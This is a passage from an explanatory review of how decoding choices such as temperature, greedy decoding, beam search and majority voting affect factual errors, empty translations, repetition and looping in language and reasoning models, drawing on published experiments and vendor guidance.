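In the smaller model, factual-nucleus sampling alone reduced the named-entity error by 10 points, further training alone reduced it by 21, and the two together reduced it by 29. In the largest model, which method was most factual depended on the measure. The combination had the lowest named-entity error, but greedy decoding without further training had the highest entailment ratio.

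### Uncertainty about facts and freedom of wording

Factual-nucleus sampling relies only on a token's position in the sentence, although some sentences state their main fact early. Chang and colleagues at Amazon developed REAL sampling to estimate where an error is likely.

A model's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when it should sample cautiously. Its probabilities may be spread out because it doesn't know who wrote a film, which calls for caution, or because a new sentence could begin in many good ways, which doesn't. Chang and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text. Larger models should be more certain when a question has a definite answer, but even a very large model should remain uncertain when many words would do.

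They trained a small model to predict how entropy falls as model size grows, using seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Extending this curve gives an estimate of the entropy of an infinitely large model. The gap, r, between the current model's predicted entropy and this estimate represents uncertainty that better knowledge would remove. REAL sampling then sets

p = exp(−r / c)

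where c is a constant that controls how varied the text is. With c = 2, a gap of 0.2 gives p = 0.90, which leaves many words available, while a gap of 2 gives p = 0.37.

On Lee and colleagues' test, REAL sampling had a named-entity error of 38.9%, compared with 40.2% for top-p sampling when its text was similarly varied. Human raters judged REAL sampling more factual in 52 comparisons, less factual in 41 and tied in 107, and the difference between 52 and 41 could easily be due to chance.

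At its most conservative settings, REAL sampling had a slightly lower named-entity error than greedy decoding. Chang and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, does not always produce the fewest hallucinations. They found similar overall trends when they scored three sentences per continuation instead of one.

### Differences between subjects

In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li and colleagues tested post-trained models on about 200 questions in each of five subjects. GPT-4 split the answers into separate statements and judged whether each was true. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject.

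The table shows the average percentage of false statements per answer. Top-p sampling used p = 0.5. The averages in the last row weight each subject equally.

| Subject | ChatGPT, greedy | ChatGPT, top-p | Llama 2 7B, greedy | Llama 2 7B, top-p | Llama 2 7B, factual-nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 14.0 | 14.6 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 29.1 |
| Science | 6.4 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 11.3 |
| Finance | 13.6 | 13.2 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
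| Education | 17.2 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| General knowledge | 17.9 | 19.1 | 33.2 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| Average | 13.8 | 13.9 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 24.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that sampling causes more hallucinations in specialist subjects such as science, and greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones such as education. The evidence for this pattern is weak. ChatGPT's results on general knowledge contradict it, and the paper reports Llama's science result with top-p sampling as 15.1% in one table and 13.1% in another. If the lower figure is correct, sampling produced fewer hallucinations than greedy decoding. In biomedicine and science, the error rates also rose and fell with no steady trend as p changed.

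Greedy decoding and sampling have almost identical averages, whereas the gap was large in 2022. The milder sampling probably explains part of the change. At p = 0.5, top-p sampling always picks the top token if its probability is at least 50%, just as greedy decoding does. Factual-nucleus sampling also lost most of its advantage, and its average is only 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary top-p sampling. Giving Llama 2 web search results lowered its average from 25% to 19%, a much larger improvement than any change in decoding.

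### Early errors that later text supports

A low temperature can also cause errors in long text if the model's most probable opening is wrong and the rest of the answer stays consistent with it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination for this reason. A wrong token drawn by sampling can have the same effect, but greedy decoding repeats the same wrong opening almost every time.

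Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied such errors with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a certain number prime? The answer was always yes.
- Did a US senator ever represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer was always no.
- Does a list of 12 flights contain a route between two cities? The answer was always no.

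ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began their answers with "Yes" or "No", although these questions take several steps to work out. When that first answer was wrong, they then justified it. For example, GPT-4 said 9,677 was not prime because it equaled 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9,677.

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. Averaged across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of these errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations, through which a false premise in the text makes related false statements more probable.

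Changing the temperature made little difference. The table gives the number of wrong answers to the 1,500 questions:

| Setting | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 902 | 1,251 |
| T = 0.6 | 872 | 1,226 |
| T = 0.9 | 878 | 1,237 |
| Greedy, with "Let's think step by step" | 141 | 58 |

GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding, while random guessing would have scored 50%. It must have strongly favoured the wrong first word on most questions, so sampling rarely produced the right one. Asking for the reasoning first removed most of the errors because the model no longer had to commit to an answer in its first word. Beam search might also help by tracking several possible openings at once, but Zhang and colleagues could not test it through OpenAI's service.

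Both models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues chose questions likely to trigger the problem. Newer models that reason before answering avoid this form of it more often, but an error in the reasoning can still cause mistakes in later steps.

### How far an error spreads in ordinary long answers

In a biography, later statements depend less on earlier ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and greedy decoding in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as a birth date, and had the model continue. The share of true statements in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over the whole continuation it rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

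False statements still tended to occur next to each other, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring statements. If 9% of statements are false, this correlation means that roughly 18% are false after a false statement and 8% after a true one, although Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in long answers from newer open models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size. Bigger models made fewer errors overall, although Chakrabarti describes them as less reliable. Between the smallest and largest models, the chance of an unsupported claim fell from 74% to 29% after a supported claim, and the ratios imply a fall from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported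 one.

Chakrabarti repeated the analysis with greedy decoding and at T = 0.5, and errors still clustered, so random draws cannot be the only cause. One error may lead to another, as in Zhang and colleagues' questions, or the model may know little about one part of the subject and make several unrelated errors there. Chakrabarti found the same clustering within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so it cannot come only from answers that were wrong throughout. Gaps in the model's knowledge of one part of a subject remain a possible explanation.

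Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that gaps in knowledge cause errors in long text. When they asked for longer biographies, the share of true statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. The length of the preceding text did not cause the drop, because a 200-word section on a person's career was equally accurate after a short section and after a long one. GPT-4o was more accurate when it divided 400 words between a person's early life and career (88.3% of statements were true) than when it wrote all 400 on one of those topics (86.0%).

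Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then adds less certain ones to fill the requested length. Lowering the temperature cannot prevent this, since the model already used greedy decoding for all these biographies. Asking for 100 words instead of 500 reduced the share of false statements from 9.5% to 5.5%, but also left out many true ones.

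## When the most probable text is empty, repetitive or endless

Decoding that aims for the highest probability can return an empty text, repeat one phrase or never finish. These failures mostly leave no usable answer rather than add false statements, but they still lower accuracy scores because most tests count a missing answer as wrong. They also help explain why some companies now advise against low temperatures for models that reason before answering.

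### Translations with no words

Machine translation gave an early and extreme example. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences, because beam search may miss it.

Their method relies on the fact that adding a token always lowers the probability of a text. If the search has already found a complete translation with a probability of 1%, it can discard every partial translation below 1%, because no continuation could raise its probability. This removes enough candidates to make an exact search possible, though the search is still too slow for everyday use.

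The table compares the results. BLEU scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Search method | BLEU | Most probable text missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Greedy decoding and beam search never returned an empty translation, but only because they failed to find the most probable text. When the beam was widened to 100 partial texts, beam search found the most probable text slightly more often, and its translations became shorter and worse.

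An empty text can be the most probable output, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a translation needs 20 tokens, and at each position the model gives one suitable token a probability of about 70% and another about 30%. Suppose it also gives a 0.1% probability to ending the text before the first token. The most probable full translation then has a probability of about 0.08% (0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times), which is lower than the 0.1% for the empty text.

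The most probable full translation uses the 70% word at each of the 20 positions, so its probability is about 0.7^20, or 0.08%. The empty translation involves only one choice, so its probability stays at 0.1%. This makes it the most probable text, although the model writes a full translation 99.9% of the time.

The result depends on length. If the translation needed only 10 tokens, the best full version would have a probability of 2.8%, making it far more probable than the empty one. At 40 tokens, its probability would be less than one in a million. Stahlberg and Byrne likewise found that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

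Many translations were still too short when empty ones were forbidden. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the original, many were still less than half as long. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. High probability was therefore useful for choosing among translations of the same length, but a poor basis for choosing the length.

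### Why a low temperature does not usually return an empty text

Lowering the temperature does not lead to the empty translation, because it sharpens the probabilities at each position separately. At the first position, ending the text has a 0.1% chance and the best first word has about 70%, and a lower temperature widens that gap. Power sampling, described earlier, aims to sharpen the probabilities of whole texts instead. That favors the empty translation, which has a probability of 0.1%, over the best full translation, which has 0.08%.

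The table applies each method to the example. A token temperature of 0.25 sharpens as strongly as raising the probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power.

| Method | Empty text | Best full translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Each token at T = 0.25 | almost 0% | 51.5% |
| Whole texts to the fourth power | 56% | 23% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Exact search | 100% | 0% |

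In this case, greedy decoding does better because it misses the most probable text, which is empty. A method that sampled exactly from the fourth-power distribution would return an empty text more than half the time. The overly short texts in Talwar and colleagues' training experiment were a milder version of this problem.

### A fault in the model or in the search

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the translation models for failing to account properly for whether a translation conveys the content of the original. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the search for the mode, the single most probable outcome. They argued that when a model spreads its probability over a huge number of texts, the mode is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

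The example above has two suitable words at each of 20 positions, which gives more than a million full translations. Their combined probability is 99.9%, but each has a probability below 0.1%. Judging the model by its single most probable output would ignore all of them.

Eikema and Aziz measured how spread out the probability is in real translation models. They trained models to translate between English and each of three languages (German, Nepali and Sinhala), in both directions, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence at T = 1. Each range in the table covers several language directions.

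| | Sentences like the training text | Separate test, German | Separate test, Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability covered by the 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search translation appeared among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

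For Nepali and Sinhala, 1,000 sampled translations on the separate test covered less than 1% of the probability on average. Even the translation found by beam search was usually too improbable to appear among them.

Empty translations were also rare. Depending on the language direction and the test, 3% to 33% of sentences had at least one empty translation among 1,000 samples, and those sentences averaged only 1.2. That rate of 0.12% is close to the 0.1% in the example, so an empty translation can plausibly be the mode even when it is this rare.

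The samples matched human translations better than beam search did in length and usually in word choice, but a single sample was a worse translation on average. On the separate tests, samples scored 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 28.6. Eikema and Aziz therefore proposed drawing many translations and keeping the one most similar to the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

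The two explanations are compatible. Giving an empty translation a probability of 0.1% is a small error in the overall distribution, but it is enough to make that translation the mode, the single most probable output. Better models can reduce this error. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, the share of sentences with an empty mode fell to 25.8% with a larger model. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, agrees with Eikema and Aziz that critics should look at the entire distribution. It also examines what causes bad modes and whether methods that seek the mode can still be useful.

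The mode is much more informative for short factual answers. A model may assign 90% of the probability to "Canberra", an answer of one or two tokens, so the most probable answer is also the one it usually gives. The mode becomes less representative as texts get longer and the number of acceptable wordings grows.

### Why repeated phrases become more probable

When a language model continues a story or an article, choosing high-probability text more often produces repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

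| Source of the text | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 28.94% |
| T = 0.7 with top-k sampling (k = 40) | 8.86% |
| T = 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.36% |
| T = 1 | 0.22% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |

In one example, beam search began a quotation about a scientific study and then repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico until the text was cut off. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, it often avoided repetition only because the most probable continuation it found was to stop immediately, as in translation.

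Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. This was true of the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even of phrases sampled at random. Once the phrase's next token ranks first at every position, greedy decoding repeats the phrase until it reaches the length limit or another token ranks first.

Sampling can break the loop by drawing a different token. Suppose a phrase has 30 tokens, and at each one the model gives 99% to continuing the phrase and 1% to a single alternative that would end it. The effect of temperature is large:

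| | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the loop during one repetition | 26% | 4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Average number of repetitions before leaving | 4 | 24 | 327 | never |

The calculation holds the probability of continuing the loop at 99%. If that probability rises with each repetition, as Holtzman and colleagues observed, a model that does not leave the loop early may stay in it for far longer, even at T = 1.

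People don't write the most probable text either. GPT-2 gave the tokens in greedy text a geometric mean probability of about 67%, but those in human text only 8%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, even a much better text predictor would give some dull or repetitive texts a higher probability than good ones.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) instead trace the problem to the training text. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and repetition in a model's output. When they selectively blocked a model's attention to repeated words during training, its output became much less repetitive. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed how the model used the repetition and measured the effect.

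### How lost text becomes a factual error

An empty translation contains no false statements, and a model stuck in a loop may repeat a true statement thousands of times. Such output becomes a factual error only when someone needed an answer and it is missing, cut off or filled in wrongly by software.

Suppose a model correctly solves 80% of the problems it finishes, but loops endlessly on 30 out of 100. If the loops are unrelated to difficulty, it solves 56 problems instead of 80. A test that records only right and wrong answers would show a 24-point loss, even though the model gave no additional false answers.

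Grading software can record an unfinished response as a false answer. Many grading programs look for a number near the end of a response, and if a calculation was cut off, that number could be an intermediate result. An experiment needs to count unfinished responses separately from fabrications, as with the endless output in Roig's document test.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, before giving a final answer. Along the way, they often restate a fact, check a step or go back to try another approach. All of this is useful, but each can return the model to an earlier point in its reasoning.

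In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. The rates under greedy decoding included these:

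| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |

Besides differing in size, the two models were teacher and student. OpenThinker3 learned to reason from text that QwQ had written, a kind of training called distillation. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what the student learned are a key cause of loops.

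Looping was also more common on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The Qwen and Phi-4 reasoning models looped often, but the corresponding ordinary chat models rarely did.

One problem involved 12 letters arranged in pairs to form two-letter words. OpenThinker3 counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word was a sorted pair, and eventually repeated the same statement endlessly. Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ the text from just before the final loop, and it continued with greedy decoding and made substantial progress. Greedy decoding alone was therefore not enough to cause a loop at that point.

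In another problem, about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3 made a mistake that led to a contradiction. It restarted several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time, so the loop repeated a whole line of reasoning rather than a single sentence.

### Why an easy step can win over a useful one

Pipis and colleagues attribute the first kind of loop to some steps being harder to learn than others. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. With greedy decoding, the teacher would always move forward.

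The student has learned to restate the fact, but not to pick the right one of five possible next steps for this problem. Training rewards it for giving high probability to the teacher's text, so it does best by splitting the remaining 70% evenly among the five steps. Each step then gets 14%, and restating the fact ranks first with 30%.

In general, if p is the probability of the easy step and n is the number of next steps that the student cannot tell apart, each of those steps has a probability of (1 − p) / n. Greedy decoding chooses the easy step whenever

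p > (1 − p) / n

The easy step leads back to the same point, where greedy decoding chooses it again. The softmax formula gives the effect of temperature in this example:

| Chance at each visit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the fact | 30% | 48% | 81% | 100% |
| Taking the right next step | 14% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Sampling at T = 1 gives the student a chance to leave the loop, but it is still four times as likely to take a wrong step as the right one. Raising the temperature therefore does not give the student the knowledge it lacks.

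To test this explanation, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial puzzle. The model had to walk from a start point to a hub, choose the right one of five branches and follow it to a goal. In the training examples, the walk continued from the hub down the right branch half the time, explored a wrong one 20% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time.

With greedy decoding, the trained model often moved back and forth between the start and the hub and solved almost none of the puzzles. At T = 1, it solved 72%, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly. When the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, greedy decoding hardly looped and solved nearly all the puzzles.

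### Loops from small errors that recur

Loops can also arise when the student has learned almost the right probabilities. In another version of the puzzle, the training examples showed random choices among the five branches, with a return to the start after each wrong one. A perfect student would give each branch a probability of 20%.

The trained model came close to this, but it tended to favour the same branch each time it returned to the hub, and its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model repeatedly followed a branch it had already found to be wrong and solved only 44% of the puzzles.

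The model solved about 99% of the problems at the temperatures above 0 that Pipis and colleagues tested. Its walks at T = 1 averaged 29.6 steps, close to a perfect student's 29.9. A higher temperature was an effective remedy here because the errors in the probabilities were small.

Training can remove such loops without any randomness in decoding. Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to favour unvisited branches, lowering the probability of each visited branch by 10 percentage points. A model trained on these examples solved every puzzle with greedy decoding and never repeated a branch.

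A final experiment supports the view that repetitive training text makes loops harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every 1,000 training examples with an endless loop between the start and the hub. The trained model began normally, but once it entered a loop, the probability of continuing rose towards 100%. In a model trained without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

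### A remedy or a way to hide the fault

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap". They argue that raising it reduces looping but doesn't fix the errors in learning. Their experiments on real models fit this view. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models seldom looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher did.

In the puzzle experiments, sampling produced answers but wasted many steps when the model's probabilities were badly wrong, and it worked as well as perfect learning when they were nearly right. For a user who can't change the model, even an inefficient solution is better than an endless loop, but a developer can also improve the training.

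The puzzle is far simpler than mathematical reasoning, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other causes probably contribute to real loops. After Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in how they had trained the puzzle models, they retrained the affected models and updated the figures. Their main conclusions did not change, and the error did not affect the AIME experiments.

Some reasoning models rarely loop even with greedy decoding, as QwQ's rate of 4% shows. Those experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish how often the leading commercial models would loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest that any model might loop on problems that are hard enough for it, but they did not test this. In Roig's document test, newer open models also produced endless output more often at low temperatures.

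### How companies changed their advice

Most developers of open reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. This is the opposite of the usual advice to use a low temperature for questions with a correct answer, because a reasoning model has to finish its working before it can answer.

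Google gave similar advice for a commercial model in November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide explains that earlier models often benefited from changes to temperature, but that Gemini 3's reasoning is optimized for the default. It also tells developers to remove low temperatures they had set for repeatable output.

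Google's warning matches what Pipis and colleagues found in open models. But Google gave no looping rates, so a developer cannot tell from the guide whether a temperature of 0.7 would cause loops in one response in ten or one in ten thousand.

Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* only discouraged changes to temperature, top-p and top-k, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on July 21, 2026, ignores any values that developers set. The newer model's reference page, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.

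The change also applies to later models. Google announced that future generations would return an error if a request included any of the three settings. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* and a Google guide for developers moving to Gemini 4 both repeat the instruction to delete the settings.

Google gives a broader reason in that guide than in the earlier warning about loops, saying that the model "manages its own sampling" for the best results. The phrase could mean either that Google has chosen fixed settings that work well or that the system adjusts them for each task.

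Google instead advises developers who want repeatable output to write explicit rules for their task in the system instruction, which is text the model receives from the developer before the user's request. Such rules can make one response much more probable than the others, for example by requiring a one-word answer in a fixed format. The model still samples at random, so if it is split 60 to 40 between two answers, it could produce either one.

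In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting for GPT-6 Astra. For models like these, whether a temperature of 0 or 1 gives more accurate answers no longer matters in practice, and outsiders cannot easily test it. If a service ignores the setting without returning an error, a developer may believe that a temperature of 0 is making answers more reliable when it has no effect.

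People who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can still set the temperature. LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, lists a temperature of 1 among the configurable options for Google's Gemma 4, with the same top-k and top-p values as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commercial services also keep the setting, including Cohere's and Mistral's, according to their guides. These users can lower the temperature for short answers and raise it if a reasoning model starts to loop.

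## Drawing several answers and comparing them

Some methods draw several answers to the same question and compare them. This is useful only if the answers differ, so most of these methods need a temperature above 0. Software can return the most common answer, which often improves accuracy on problems that take several steps of reasoning. It can also treat disagreement as a warning that the model may be wrong. Neither approach helps when the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

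### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a voting method called self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. A prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The model responds to the question several times, sampling at a temperature such as 0.7.
3. Software extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer.

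In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25, through different calculations. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

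Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to a wrong route and 35% and 25% to two right ones (these numbers are invented). If a single token decides the route, greedy decoding takes the wrong one every time. A vote counts the two right routes together, so the right answer gets 60% of the votes on average. The vote returns the right answer 75% of the time with 11 responses and 90% with 40.

A low temperature can remove this advantage, as the softmax formula shows for the same example:

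| Final answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 miles (right) | 60% | 54% | 42% | 0% |
| 40 miles (wrong) | 40% | 46% | 58% | 100% |

At T = 0.25, the wrong answer has become the more common one, so extra votes make the result worse.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 responses to each question in their main experiments. The results for PaLM 540B included these percentages of correct answers:

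| Test | Greedy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions, from memory) | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 80.7 |

The gains were largest in mathematics. HotpotQA improved by 5 points, but its questions combine several facts, so they also require some reasoning.

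The benefit came from the vote, because individual samples were often worse than the greedy response. With UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding scored 23.6% on AQuA, a single sampled response scored 19.7%, and a vote over ten samples scored 25.3%. When Wang and colleagues instead took the ten responses from beam search, which produces more similar responses, the vote scored 21.2%.

Generating 40 responses takes about 40 times as much compute as generating one, but Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 give most of the gain. Stopping early can also save compute. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, tested a rule that stops once one answer leads by three votes, or after nine responses. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, it was as accurate as a vote over 17 responses and used 21% of the tokens.

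Voting has less room to improve the accuracy of better models. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini answered about 96% of the GSM8K questions correctly with five votes. Li and Long showed that nine votes beat one for Qwen2.5-7B, but the differences for gpt-4.1-mini were too small to tell which was best.

### When more votes make the answer worse

A vote favours whichever final answer is most probable, whether or not it is true. The table gives the chance that the right answer wins if the draws are independent and a random choice settles ties:

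| Probabilities in a single draw | 1 draw | 5 | 11 | 40 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 40%, two wrong answers 30% each | 40% | 45% | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Right 30%, wrong answers 50% and 20% | 30% | 26% | 20% | 7% | below 0.1% |

The right answer can win the vote without a majority if it is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over several less common wrong answers. The right answer then wins more often as more answers are drawn. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer rarely wins once many answers are drawn.

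If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding needs only one response to get the same result as a vote over unlimited responses. It is always right on the 40% question and always wrong on the 30% question. Temperature does not change how single tokens rank by probability, so the vote approaches the greedy answer at any temperature. When the model reasons first, many different texts can end in the same answer, and a vote adds up their probabilities. This is why voting helps more with reasoning than with recalling a single fact.

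Li and Long proved how quickly the vote settles. If the right answer is the most probable one, the chance that a vote over b responses goes wrong is at most

(m − 1) × exp(−b × s), with s = −ln(1 − (√p − √q)²)

where m is the number of different answers, p is the probability of the right one and q is that of its closest rival. At 80% against 20%, every ten extra votes divide this limit by about nine. At 40% against 30%, it takes about 96 extra votes to halve it. If a wrong answer is the most probable, the right answer's chance of winning shrinks exponentially in the same way.

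In practice, the most common answer is often wrong. Li and Long drew nine responses to each problem in MATH500, the set of competition problems from the power sampling experiments. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which accuracy rose at first and then fell as the number of responses increased. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that accuracy always improves with more responses.

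A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this pattern. Suppose that each question has only one competing wrong answer, and that the right answer has a probability of 80% on half of the questions and 45% on the other half. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one response and 67% with a vote among five. The vote of five is already right on nearly all the easy questions, so adding more responses mainly lowers accuracy on the hard ones. Average accuracy drops to 63% with 41 responses and 54% with 201.

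In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 responses at T = 0.7 to each of 198 difficult science questions from GPQA. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Voting can raise average accuracy because the gains on some questions are larger than the losses on others. If the right answer has a probability of 10%, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and is the most likely answer, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. Bahuguna found gains of as much as 70 points on a few questions, which outweighed smaller losses on many others.

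### The best temperature for voting

Recent work favours a temperature near 1 when there are many votes and a lower one when there are few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) suggested that unmodified sampling might improve on the settings Wang and colleagues tried, because it draws answers in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

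In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mathematics problems to test how temperature affects majority voting. Raising the temperature made single responses less accurate, but it made the vote more accurate if they drew enough responses for its result to stabilise. With that many responses, the best temperature was often close to 1.0. With fewer, it was lower, because a flatter distribution needs more votes before the most likely answer reliably wins.

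They also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each question. After five responses, it measures the gap between the shares of the two leading answers and compares it with 1.16/√N, where N is the number of responses. With 40 responses, this threshold is 0.18. The temperature falls by 0.1 if the gap is more than 0.05 below the threshold and rises by 0.1 if the gap is more than 0.05 above it. The method adjusts the temperature once more halfway through.

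Qwen2.5-7B, given 40 responses per question on the MATH test, scored an average of 51.8% across ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, and 54.9% at the best of them. With the adjustable method starting from the same ten temperatures, it scored 53.2% on average and 55.1% at best. The method therefore mainly helps users who start with a poor temperature.

Li and Long provide some further support for a temperature of 1. They compared 27 setups for Qwen2.5-7B and 25 for gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, and the setup with the fewest errors used T = 1 for both models. But several other Qwen setups were within 0.6 points of the best one. All these experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show which temperature is best for voting on factual questions.

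### Choosing among longer texts

Voting needs answers that software can match, such as numbers. Two biographies of the same person will almost never have the same wording, even if they agree on every fact.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Kumar and Byrne applied to translation in 2004 and Eikema and Aziz later combined with random sampling, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It returns the candidate text y′ with the highest average score

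(1/n) × Σ G(y_i, y′)

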